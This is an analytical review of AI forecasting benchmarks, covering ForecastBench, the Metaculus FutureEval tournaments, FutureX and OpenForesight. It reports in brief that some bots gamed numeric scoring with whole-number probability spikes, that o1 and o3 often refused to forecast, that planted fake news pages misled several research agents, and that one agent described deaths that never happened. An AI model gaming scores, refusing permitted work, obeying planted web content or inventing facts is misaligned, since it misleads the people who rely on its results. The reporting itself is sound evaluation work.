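In August 2026, Dominus calculated that a forecaster who simply repeated the market price given in the prompt would have a Brier Index of 70.93 on market questions. Repeating the newer price from the due date, which a system with web access might look up, would give 72.26. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so copying alone could not explain either score. Of the 273 entries in the ranking, 204 scored 70.93 or lower.

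The institute's own models depended heavily on seeing the market price. In 30 pairs of runs, their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored even higher. Bridgewater's system did not see the market price, but beat it on the 76 market questions of July 2024 by 0.085 to 0.096.

A system can also use the market price without copying it. Cassi's system reconsiders any forecast that differs greatly from the market's, so its forecasts are not independent of the price even when they are more accurate than it. The superforecasters could have used the prices in the same way, because they saw them too.

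Murphy measured how much several systems improved on a simple rule that uses no language model. For market questions, the rule forecasts the market price. For dataset questions, it forecasts the usual frequency of Yes for that kind of question. On 400 questions from October and November 2025, the rule had an overall index of 69.9. Cassi's system scored 70.8, which was not significantly better. Grok 4.20 and another specialised system, Foresight-32B, each answered only half of the questions, and neither was significantly better than the rule on its half.

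Murphy's own agent beat the rule, scoring 73.3, but its significant gains came on dataset questions. Murphy ran it later as a backtest, while the other systems had forecast live. The result is weak evidence about the systems of July 2026, because Cassi had improved its system by then.

### The test of 527 entries against the market

Dominus also compared the market with all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. The comparison used the adjusted score, which is negative for a forecaster who beat the market. Dominus resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to see whether its average score could plausibly be zero.

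With 527 tests, some entries will look better than the market by luck. Dominus therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Before the correction, two entries stood out as better.

| Forecaster | Adjusted score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
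|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, entry of May 2026 | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Luck could account for both entries that looked significantly better than the market. Ninety of the 527 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would still look significantly better by chance.

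Dominus nevertheless thinks it fair to read these two results without the correction, because the institute and Good Judgment had already singled out the two forecasters. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's main point of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it led the same ranking, on many of the same questions, and the best of several hundred entries probably owes part of its lead to luck. This objection is weaker against the institute's claim of parity than it would be against a claim of superiority, because systems from three separate teams came close to the superforecasters.

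The adjusted score compares entries with the price on the due date, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompt. This test is stricter than Dominus suggests in describing the 442 entries as worse than the price they were given. The 527 entries probably also include the institute's runs without prices, since Dominus used all the published forecast files. If so, some entries scored worse than the price when their prompts included no price at all.

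An AI system can match the superforecasters without demonstrably beating the market. The institute compared AI systems with the superforecasters on dataset and market questions together, while Dominus compared each entry with the market price on market questions alone. The superforecasters' own lead over the market is uncertain because only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Their confidence interval on the Brier Index runs from about 72.6 to 79.6, and Cassi's runs from 73.3 to 80.9. The market's score of 72.3 is just below both intervals. The intervals are so wide that Cassi's one-point lead over the superforecasters means little.

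### Why the superforecasters' index fell

In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed and their adjusted score was still −0.0173. Dominus traced the fall to the formula that converts an adjusted score s into an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + s))

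The anchor C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. It rose by 37% in four months because the pool of resolved questions became harder for the market.

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score s | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| C + s | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the due-date price (s = 0) | 76.3 | 72.3 |

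The superforecasters' lead over the due-date price also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3, because the same difference in Brier score converts to fewer index points when the scores are higher.

The same anchor applies to every forecaster on a given day, so the change in the anchor does not explain why Cassi overtook the superforecasters. The best AI system's index of 75.8 in April corresponds to an adjusted score of about +0.002, slightly worse than the market. Cassi's May entry reached an adjusted score of −0.022, which would have given it an index of about 81.5 in April. A reader who compared its 76.6 in August with the superforecasters' 80.3 in April would wrongly conclude that it was still well behind. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score instead, and marking it in the published ranking as the score to copy.

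### Interest-rate decisions and the next human round

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. It used a backtest starting in November 2024 and controlled for the model's knowledge cutoff. Good Judgment and Harford both report that the AI system matched the market.

The system's explanations suggest why. Before the Fed's April 2026 decision, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, it started from Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. The superforecasters gave a September 2025 cut a 100% chance, while the market stood in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90% before catching up. The Fed cut rates, but one correct forecast is little evidence that complete certainty was justified, and a forecast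 of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.006 worse.

The Fed normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen. The superforecasters' longer record is better evidence of an advantage in this area. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times analysis in which the superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025.

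Good Judgment also argues that an AI system anchored to market prices "structurally cannot" resist a market overreaction. It gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures prices shifted sharply towards an end to interest-rate rises, while the superforecasters correctly made little change to their forecasts. The argument applies only to systems that depend on market prices, and developers can withhold those prices, as Bridgewater did in some of its tests.

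Good Judgment also pointed to the professional forecasters' lead over bots in Metaculus tournaments, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this lead was no longer statistically significant by summer 2026.

A new round in which superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions would remove the need to extrapolate. The institute planned one for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, was still citing the July announcement in late November.

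Such a round may no longer provide a purely human baseline. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Good Judgment expects that repeating the 2024 design would only produce another baseline that becomes outdated. It would prefer a continuing contest in which decision-makers propose the questions and both people and AI systems can update their forecasts.

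## FutureEval: Metaculus tournaments between bots and professional forecasters

Since 2024, Metaculus has run live tournaments in which bots and people forecast the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported parity between AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench, but the main weakness of that comparison was that the two groups had answered different questions. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem. Metaculus renamed the series from AI Benchmarking to FutureEval in February 2026.

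A bot is a program that reads a question, researches it with the help of a language model and submits a forecast. Anyone can enter a bot. The bots compete against ten "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus selects for an excellent record on its site and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly.

### How a tournament works

The spring 2026 tournament, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ran from 7 January to 15 April. It had 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers competing for $50,000 in prizes. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. The bots answered without human help, and the schedule left their developers little chance to step in. Developers could improve a bot during the season, for example by switching it to a newer model.

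Metaculus scored 297 questions of three types.

| Type | Share of questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 56% | Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026? | Yes |
| Numeric | 31% | What will the average US price of regular gasoline be in April 2026? | $4.103 a gallon |
| Multiple choice | 13% | Where will March 2026 rank among the warmest Marches on record? | 2nd or 3rd |

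The professionals answered a random third of the questions, 99 of which counted. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid the forecasts and comments from the bots so that they could not copy them. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days, and Metaculus scored both sides' forecasts as they stood at the close. A professional who forecast on the first day and did not update therefore had older news than the bots.

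### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

The tournament ranks bots by their peer scores, which are a form of the logarithmic score:

peer score = 100 × ln(p / g)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities the other forecasters gave it. Suppose three bots give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. For the first bot, g is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, so its score is 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.49) = 49. The other two bots score 6 and −55. Peer scores always add up to zero, so a bot can raise its score only if the others' combined score falls. Because a peer score depends on who else enters, it is a poor measure of progress from one season to the next.

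To compare bots with people, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score, which has only two participants:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

Both probabilities are again those given to the actual outcome. If the bots forecast 70% and the professionals forecast 80%, the bots score −13 if the event happens and +41 if it does not. If the true chance is 80%, the bots lose 2.6 points on average. On a numeric question, each side submits a probability distribution, and the score compares how much probability each side put near the true value.

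Each team has ten members. Metaculus takes the median of their forecasts on binary questions and averages their distributions on numeric questions. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Combining the forecasts keeps one member's mistake from ruining the team's score. It also reduces the contest to a single comparison, which matters because if 173 bots were compared with the professionals individually, a few would probably look as good by luck alone.

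Metaculus chooses the team of ten bots by total peer score on the questions that the professionals did not answer. If it chose the ten best bots on the shared questions, luck would also distort the result, because the selection would partly reward bots that happened to do well on those questions. In spring, eight of the ten bots selected for the team also finished in the top ten on all questions. Cassi's system, which had come closest to the superforecasters on ForecastBench, finished sixth overall but missed the team. The method is fair, but nobody could have named the team before the season began, because the questions used to select it come from the same months.

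### The gap from 2024 to 2026

Negative scores mean that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | < 0.001 |
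| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 |

The summer score comes from Wilson, and the interval shown is derived from its p-value. For spring, Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.247, which is doubled in the table to match the two-sided values for the other seasons. Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in fall 2025, but the series has no score for it.

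A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did (for example, 45% instead of 55%). By spring 2026, the difference was about 1%.

The first four scores show no improvement, and Metaculus suggested two reasons. The 2024 tournaments had only binary questions, and the bots did badly on the multiple-choice and numeric questions in later tournaments. The professionals had also improved with practice. They had access to better AI tools too, but told Metaculus that learning to work as a team had helped more. The bots were probably improving as well. A bot that Metaculus ran on GPT-4o fell from 4th of 55 in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the fourth, mainly because better models had entered.

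The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Easier question types don't explain it either. The spring set had fewer multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst in 2025 (a score of −32.9), but reweighting the 2025 results to match the spring mix improves the score only from −20.0 to −18.7.

The spring and summer results do not show that bots and professionals are equally good, and Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie. A bot team that said 70% whenever the true chance was 80% would lose 2.6 points a question to a perfect forecaster, and a gap of that size is well within both intervals. By a rough calculation, a tournament would need about 1,650 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points, if scores varied as much as they did in spring. Collecting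 that many would take more than five years at three tournaments a year with about 100 shared questions each. The change from spring to summer is far too small to count as further progress (p = 0.784).

The professionals beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. We would expect this if the professionals were somewhat more confident. In the example with 80% and 70%, the more confident forecaster usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. The bots trailed on binary (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) and led on numeric ones (3.47), but there were too few questions of each type to rely on these differences.

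On numeric questions, Metaculus' software rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst answers. Some developers noticed that quantities such as Airbus' monthly deliveries must be whole numbers, and had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers. A person can't easily draw such a spiky distribution on the website. This raised the bots' scores without any better forecasting, so Metaculus converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

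All of the questions also resolve within a few months, so the tournaments provide no evidence about forecasts years ahead.

### Individual rankings

Metaculus ranked bots and professionals individually on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. In spring 2026, professionals took the top nine places. GreeneiBot2, which won the bot tournament, came tenth, and both it and a bot from the company Preseen finished just ahead of the last professional. In summer, according to Wilson, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten.

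The spring ranking seems to conflict with a near-tie between the teams. One likely explanation is that the professionals could see one another's forecasts. Each forecast already reflected the group's thinking, so combining them added less. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts helped more. GreeneiBot2's maker says it runs several kinds of news search at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, but on its own it scored −4.51 against the professional team.

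The ranking also uses total scores, which penalises bots that miss questions. A second Preseen bot answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. Its average score would have put it fifth, but the confidence interval for that average ran from 11 to 35, so the bot could have been the best forecaster or worse than all the professionals.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, which differ mainly in the language model they use. Most get their news from the same service, AskNews. Each bot searches for news, answers a standard prompt five times and submits a combination of the five answers. In the prompt, which is about 30 lines long, Metaculus asks the bot how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a No or a Yes. Metaculus also advises it to give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes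 slowly most of the time".

With so simple a scaffold, these bots show roughly how far a good model gets by itself.

| Season | Model of the best standard in-house bot | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th of 55 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | o1-preview | 6th of 44 |
| First quarter of 2025 | o1 | 1st of 45 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Fall 2025 | – | 14th of 134 |
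| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th of 173 |

Until mid-2025, the extra machinery that outside developers added to their bots seldom beat a newer model with a plain prompt, and Metaculus concluded that models mattered more than prompts. Many entrants were using weaker models at the time, partly because o3 was expensive. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey used a leading model. A Metaculus in-house bot with a more elaborate search still came tenth that season. Spring 2026 was the first season in which no in-house bot reached the top ten.

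Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates how much a scaffold improves a model's forecasts. In fall 2025, the five best bots running GPT-5 beat the in-house GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added about as much as nine months of model progress. That is probably an overestimate, because Metaculus picked the five bots after seeing their results, and some of their lead will have been luck.

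The spring ranking does not cleanly separate the effect of scaffolds from that of newer models. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season, while other developers could upgrade theirs. Nine of the ten best-placed outside developers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4, a newer model than the GPT-5.1 in the best in-house bot. However, newer models did not always score higher. Among the in-house bots, GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 and GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3, both set to reason at length, while o3 averaged 8.5. The confidence intervals of all three overlap.

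In spring, Metaculus ran in-house bots with eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher setting. If the setting made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this result would have a probability of 0.004, but the comparisons are not fully independent because they used the same questions. Results in 2025 were mixed, with o3 doing worse at its higher setting.

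The choice of search service made little difference. Eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, and none was clearly best. The bot with no research scored lower than the one with AskNews, but their confidence intervals overlapped. This is weak evidence against search, since a single test of this size would miss a moderate benefit, and the Berkeley and Bridgewater teams both found a substantial one.

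Metaculus also had a program rewrite the prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring the bot's forecasts closer to those of the site's crowd. The new prompt did bring them closer, but it averaged 2.76 points in the live tournament of fall 2025, compared with 4.71 for the standard prompt. Correcting the finished forecasts with Platt scaling, which had also helped FiveThirtyNine and Bridgewater's system, was more useful. It improved the bots' Brier scores from the first half of 2025 by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

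### How many bots to combine

The spring results support combining a few good bots but not adding many mediocre ones. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. The differences among these small teams were too slight to identify a best size. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at about 50.

The summer season had 274 bots. Combined, the ten best scored −0.26 and all 274 scored −12.08, so the full crowd typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did. Adding forecasters helps when they are about equally good and their errors differ. Most of the bots outside the top ten are less accurate, and many rely on the same few models and news services, so taking the median of all the forecasts doesn't remove the errors they share.

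### What the developers report

After each season, Metaculus asks developers how they built their bots. The fall 2025 survey covered 29 prize winners and 10 others. Bots that used more sources of research tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). Winners' bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. Among the winners, those who kept their bots from giving very high or very low probabilities tended to do better, presumably because one confident mistake can lose more points than a season of small gains adds. The time developers spent on a bot had almost no correlation with its score. In spring 2026, hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots.

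These correlations are useful mainly as suggestions for experiments. Prize winners have to answer the survey but other developers can choose whether to, so the unsuccessful bots in it may not be typical. The answers are also self-reported. And the features tend to occur together, so the survey can't separate their effects. For example, a developer who pays for 28 calls per question is probably also paying for a better model and more news.

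Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* analyses the 48 spring respondents whose bots competed in the main tournament. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated most strongly with success, again at 0.42. Four of the 33 features tested had p-values below 0.05, but one or two would be expected to by chance, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The developers' written advice is even harder to use, because common themes included the importance of research and the superiority of simple designs, yet the spring winner had a complex design.

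### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to the public, although they can't win prizes. The Cup has only about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. A bot from the forecasting company Mantic finished fourth in the fall 2025 Cup. In spring 2026, Preseen's bot came third, behind two people.

Rankings in the Cup look more impressive than they are because most entrants answer too few questions to collect a high total. In spring 2026, an in-house Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130, which put it in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 participants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Preseen's third place is still a strong result, but it had only a few dozen serious rivals.

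On 20 August 2026, shortly before the summer Cup gave way to the fall one, the leading places were as follows.

| Place | Forecaster | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | Human | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Human | 588 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533 |

Bots held five of the top ten places. Alexander took the spring Cup, which involves a lot of luck, as a sign that people and AI were statistically tied. de Neufville, who works with Preseen, is more cautious and compares the Cup to an exhibition match. The bots' records suggest that rankings can change a lot. The summer leader, laertes, had finished outside the top ten in the spring bot tournament. Mantic's bot came fourth in that tournament but ranked 19th on the questions it shared with the professionals.

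## FutureX and OpenForesight: questions without a fixed list of answers

Most of the questions in the Metaculus tournaments and on ForecastBench name the event in advance. If a question asks whether the US government will buy a stake in Intel, the forecaster learns that someone considers Intel a candidate. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an open-ended example, which asks what company the government will buy more than 5% of by September 2025. The forecaster has to think of Intel before estimating its chances. Chandak and colleagues argue that the ability to think of possible outcomes matters most for scientific breakthroughs and geopolitical shocks, which people often fail to anticipate.

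Yes-or-no questions can also be guessed correctly half the time, so a correct answer is weak evidence of good reasoning. This is a particular problem in training, because rewarding a lucky guess can reinforce the bad reasoning behind it. Offering more options makes guessing harder, but the options can contain clues to the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), an earlier paper from the same team, found that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice benchmarks from the options alone.

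*MIRAI* (2024) was an early test of agents that look for their own evidence. The agents forecast international events by writing code to query a database of past events and news. They often struggled to write correct code and to reason about many countries and dates at once. The researchers could afford only a few runs with a few models, so the results varied a lot. In FutureX, which followed a year later, agents could search the live web and had to answer questions about hundreds of new events every week.

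### How FutureX gathers its questions

Zeng, Liu and colleagues introduced the *FutureX* benchmark in August 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Most of them work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ByteDance also develops the Doubao models, which FutureX ranks alongside competitors' models.

To find sources, the team had an AI agent collect 2,008 websites. Language models removed duplicates and unsuitable sites, leaving 636. People then picked 195 of these, including prediction markets, news sites, entertainment rankings, government statistics pages and financial data services.

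The team wrote question templates for most sites with the help of a language model. One template is for questions about which car will hold a given rank on a given list at Dongchedi, a Chinese car review site, on a given date. The program varies the details, so one day's question might be about the most popular SUV and another's about the third-best-selling people carrier. In mid-2025, 61 daily templates and 71 weekly ones produced 61 × 7 + 71 = 498 questions a week.

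Prediction markets supplied far fewer questions. In one week of July 2025, the program collected 487 market questions and discarded 294 as harmful or subjective, such as whether a user would finish a certain book by the end of the month. It then dropped most of the yes-or-no questions, which left 36. A language model added unrelated options to the remaining questions to make them harder.

FutureX sorts questions into four difficulty levels and gives harder questions more weight in the overall score. The benchmark was still running a year later, with a question set for 19 to 25 August 2026 (*Futurex Online*).

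| Level | Type of question | Weight | Example from 2025 | Example from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few options | 10% | Will the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum go up or down on 20 August? | Will Armand Duplantis clear 6.20 metres at the Athletissima pole vault? |
| 2 | Many options, possibly several correct | 20% | Who will win the climbers' jersey at the Tour de France? | In which range will UK inflation for July fall? |
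| 3 | No options, slow-changing answer | 30% | Which films will be in the top ten of a Chinese ticketing site's ratings? | Who will win the NASCAR race in New Hampshire? |
| 4 | No options, fast-changing answer | 40% | How many billion yuan of purchases will the Shanghai–Hong Kong trading link record on 20 August? | Exactly how much revenue will Walmart report for the quarter? |

The boundaries between levels are loose. In the August 2026 set, a question about the combined number of runs in a baseball game between the White Sox and the Cubs was Level 3, while one about the number of runs in a game between the Braves and the Twins was Level 4. An agent's overall score therefore depends partly on how the organisers label similar questions.

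### How agents answer and how FutureX grades them

In the 2025 design, a program put the day's questions to every model and allowed up to 30 minutes for each. All the events resolved within about a week. A model that missed a day could not catch up later, because by then the web might contain the answers. After an event, the program visited the source website up to four times a day, and a ByteDance model extracted the answer from the page. Zeng and colleagues report that this worked more than 97% of the time.

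A single-choice question scores 1 or 0. For questions with several correct options, the paper gives two conflicting rules. In one passage, omitting a correct option halves the score and choosing a wrong one reduces it to zero. The section on metrics instead uses the F1 score, which combines the share of chosen options that are correct with the share of correct options that are chosen. An agent that picks two of three correct options plus a wrong one scores 0.67 under F1 and 0 under the first rule.

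For a ranking, an agent gets 1 for the exact list in the exact order. Otherwise it gets 0.8 times the share of items it named correctly, so the right ten films in the wrong order score 0.8, and seven of the ten score 0.56. For a number, the score is

max(0, 1 − ((Y − Ŷ)/σ)²)

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the forecast and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the past seven days. If σ is 10, a forecast that misses by 5 scores 0.75, and one that misses by 10 or more scores 0.

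None of these rules uses probabilities, so FutureX can't measure calibration, and its scores are hard to compare with Brier scores. On a single-choice question, the best strategy is to name the most likely option, even if the model has little confidence in it.

Another problem is that an agent can score well without forecasting when answers change slowly. For example, an agent that repeats today's film ranking could score 0.72 if nine of the ten films stay on the list. Zeng and colleagues excluded rankings that rarely change, such as the highest-grossing films of all time. However, their main comparison included no entry that simply repeated the latest value, so the results don't show how much the agents added by forecasting. On ForecastBench, Murphy found that a rule with no language model was hard to beat.

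### The first comparison of models

The first results cover 1,272 events between 20 July and 3 August 2025. Zeng and colleagues tested 25 systems: eight models without tools, seven commercial models with web search, eight combinations of an open-source agent program with a model, and two commercial "deep research" agents that write long reports. They left out Claude and OpenAI's deep research agent because of policy and technical problems, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 because those models often refused to predict.

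xAI's Grok-4 with search came first overall, followed by a Gemini deep research agent, OpenAI's o4-mini with search and ByteDance's Seed1.6. On Levels 1 and 2, models without any tools did well, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed1.6-Thinking beat several agents that could search. Search mattered much more on Level 3. On Level 4, even the strongest models often scored nothing. When Zeng and colleagues charted results on the two harder levels by subject, their scale stopped at 20%.

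To separate searching from forecasting, FutureX retested the models on 30 events from Levels 1 and 2 a week after the outcomes were known. Grok-4 was best at finding the answers. Tencent's Hunyuan also did well at this but much worse at predicting outcomes, so poor search doesn't explain its low forecasting score.

An agent can get a live forecasting question wrong by misinterpreting a definition. One question asked how many people would die in riots in California by the end of July 2025, and the correct answer was zero. By the time the agents answered in late July, a farmworker had died after a fall during an immigration raid. Grok-4 did not count this as a riot death and answered correctly, while GPT-4o and o4-mini counted it and chose one to five deaths. Doubao's deep research agent made a much worse error, describing about 13 deaths that had not happened and choosing 11 to 15.

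Zeng and colleagues also asked 40 people from accounting firms, consultancies and investment banks to answer 300 questions. These professionals beat the models on Levels 1, 3 and 4, but some models did better on Level 2, perhaps because people tire of comparing long lists of options. The people and the models did not answer exactly the same questions, and Zeng and colleagues call the comparison a rough indication. The professionals were not chosen for accurate forecasting, so the result doesn't show how the models compared with superforecasters.

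In a separate test on company results for the second quarter of 2025, the best models' revenue forecasts were more accurate than the average Wall Street forecast 37.5% of the time.

Live search also exposes agents to false information. Zeng and colleagues built fake news pages for five questions and linked to the relevant one in each prompt. One page supported an absurd winner of the 2026 NBA championship, such as the Shanghai Sharks, who do not play in the NBA. The fake pages misled the deep research agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba every time, although these agents also read other sources. They did not mislead Google's agent. Five questions are too few to rank the agents, and the prompts gave them the links, but a benchmark without fake pages would not reveal this weakness.

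### The ranking since then

Developers have since competed on the public ranking with scaffolds, the software built around a language model. According to *H2O.ai Super Agent Tops FutureX Leaderboard*, an announcement by the software company H2O.ai, the agent MiroFlow, running on GPT-5, took first place in October 2025 and held it for more than four months. H2O.ai then overtook it with a score of 56.0 by combining three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5. H2O.ai's entry with a single run of Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.6.

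*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) tested an agent called Milkyway on questions from one week in March 2026. Wizwand's page of published results, *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice*, lists these scores for agents that all used GPT-5.4.

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milkyway | 71.4 | 82.3 | 63.1 | 45.9 | 60.9 |
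| MiroFlow | 64.3 | 72.8 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| Flash-Searcher | 62.8 | 60.6 | 45.6 | 33.2 | 45.3 |

Agents using the same underlying model differed by more than 15 points depending on the scaffold. It is less clear which of the top two agents is better. Their Level 1 scores match 10 and 9 correct answers out of 14, so Milkyway's seven-point lead there may come from a single question. Milkyway also scored higher on Level 2 than on Level 1, so a higher level is not always harder.

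Scores on Levels 3 and 4 are far above those of summer 2025. Agents have very probably improved, but the questions change every week, and the scores aren't adjusted for difficulty as ForecastBench's are. This also makes it risky to compare MiroFlow's 57.5 in March with H2O.ai's earlier 56.0.

On 31 July 2026, H2O.ai announced in *H2O AI Super Agent Ranks #2 Worldwide on FutureX Overall Leaderboard* (2026) that its agent was second overall and had won three weeks that year. The announcement omits the agent's score and the leader's name. Winning some weeks out of many is weaker evidence of skill than a consistently high average, though the company presents its record as proof that the results are not luck. *FutureX-Pro* (2026) extends the benchmark with question sets on finance, retail, public health, natural disasters and search.

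### Writing questions from the news

FutureX needs a source that will publish the answer on a known date, so many of its questions are about rankings and regular statistics. News articles cover a much wider range of events, and a language model can turn them into thousands of questions. The problem is that the person or program writing the question already has the answer.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) automated this method in a benchmark called Daily Oracle. A language model summarises each article and states its main new event in one sentence. The event must have happened on the day the article was published, and if there is no such event, the model outputs that there is none. The sentence must not contain pronouns such as "he" or "it", so that it makes sense without the article. The program then turns these events into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions.

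With new questions for every day, Dai and colleagues could follow a model's accuracy over time. They found that accuracy declined as the model's training data aged, even when the model was given retrieved articles. The main cause is probably the model's lack of knowledge of recent events, though changes in question difficulty could explain part of the decline. The finding supports ForecastBench's practice of no longer using an ageing model to link different sets of questions.

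Chandak and colleagues built OpenForesight, a dataset of about 52,000 open-ended questions, without answer options, for training models. Two of the team, Shashwat Goel and Jonas Geiping, had also worked on the earlier critique of forecasting tests by Paleka and colleagues. The team took unusual care to prevent leakage, using CommonCrawl News instead of search engines. This archive stores monthly copies of news pages and does not update them later.

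The process starts with articles from *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and the *Irish Times*. The language model DeepSeek-V3 writes up to three questions from each article. Each question has background, a resolution rule and a short answer taken word for word from the article. A second model, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, checks that the article supports the answer, that the question is about the future, and that only one answer is correct. If several questions from an article pass, it keeps the best one.

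The same model then looks for wording that reveals the answer. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the exact answer, even though the prompt had told DeepSeek-V3 to avoid this. For example, if a question asked who will become prime minister of Ukraine and its background mentioned "Yulia Svyrydenko, who is about to take office", the editing model would replace her name and the detail about taking office with something general. This step fixed or removed about 90% of the affected questions, and a simple text search caught the rest. But a text search can't find indirect hints, such as a description that fits only one candidate.

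| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three questions from each of 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Valid questions | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
| After removing numerical and other unsuitable answers | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Filtering made a large difference. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions without leaked answers improved it, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more. *Curating the Future*, the version of the paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also emphasises this result. To check the finished dataset, the team gave another model each question with its source article, and that model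 found the listed answer 95% of the time.

### Grading an answer in free text

A program can't grade open-ended answers by checking for identical text, because "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same person. Chandak and colleagues instead use answer matching, in which a language model checks whether the forecaster's answer means the same thing as the correct one. In an earlier paper, they found that answer matching agrees with human graders much better than asking a model to judge an answer without showing it the correct one. They also found that switching from multiple choice to answer matching changes the ranking of several models.

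For OpenForesight, a small model grades answers during training and a larger one grades the final tests. The two models agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found their grades correct at least 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to show large differences between forecasters. But with a 5% error rate, the grader would misgrade about 15 answers in a test of 302 questions, so grading errors could explain a gap of one or two points.

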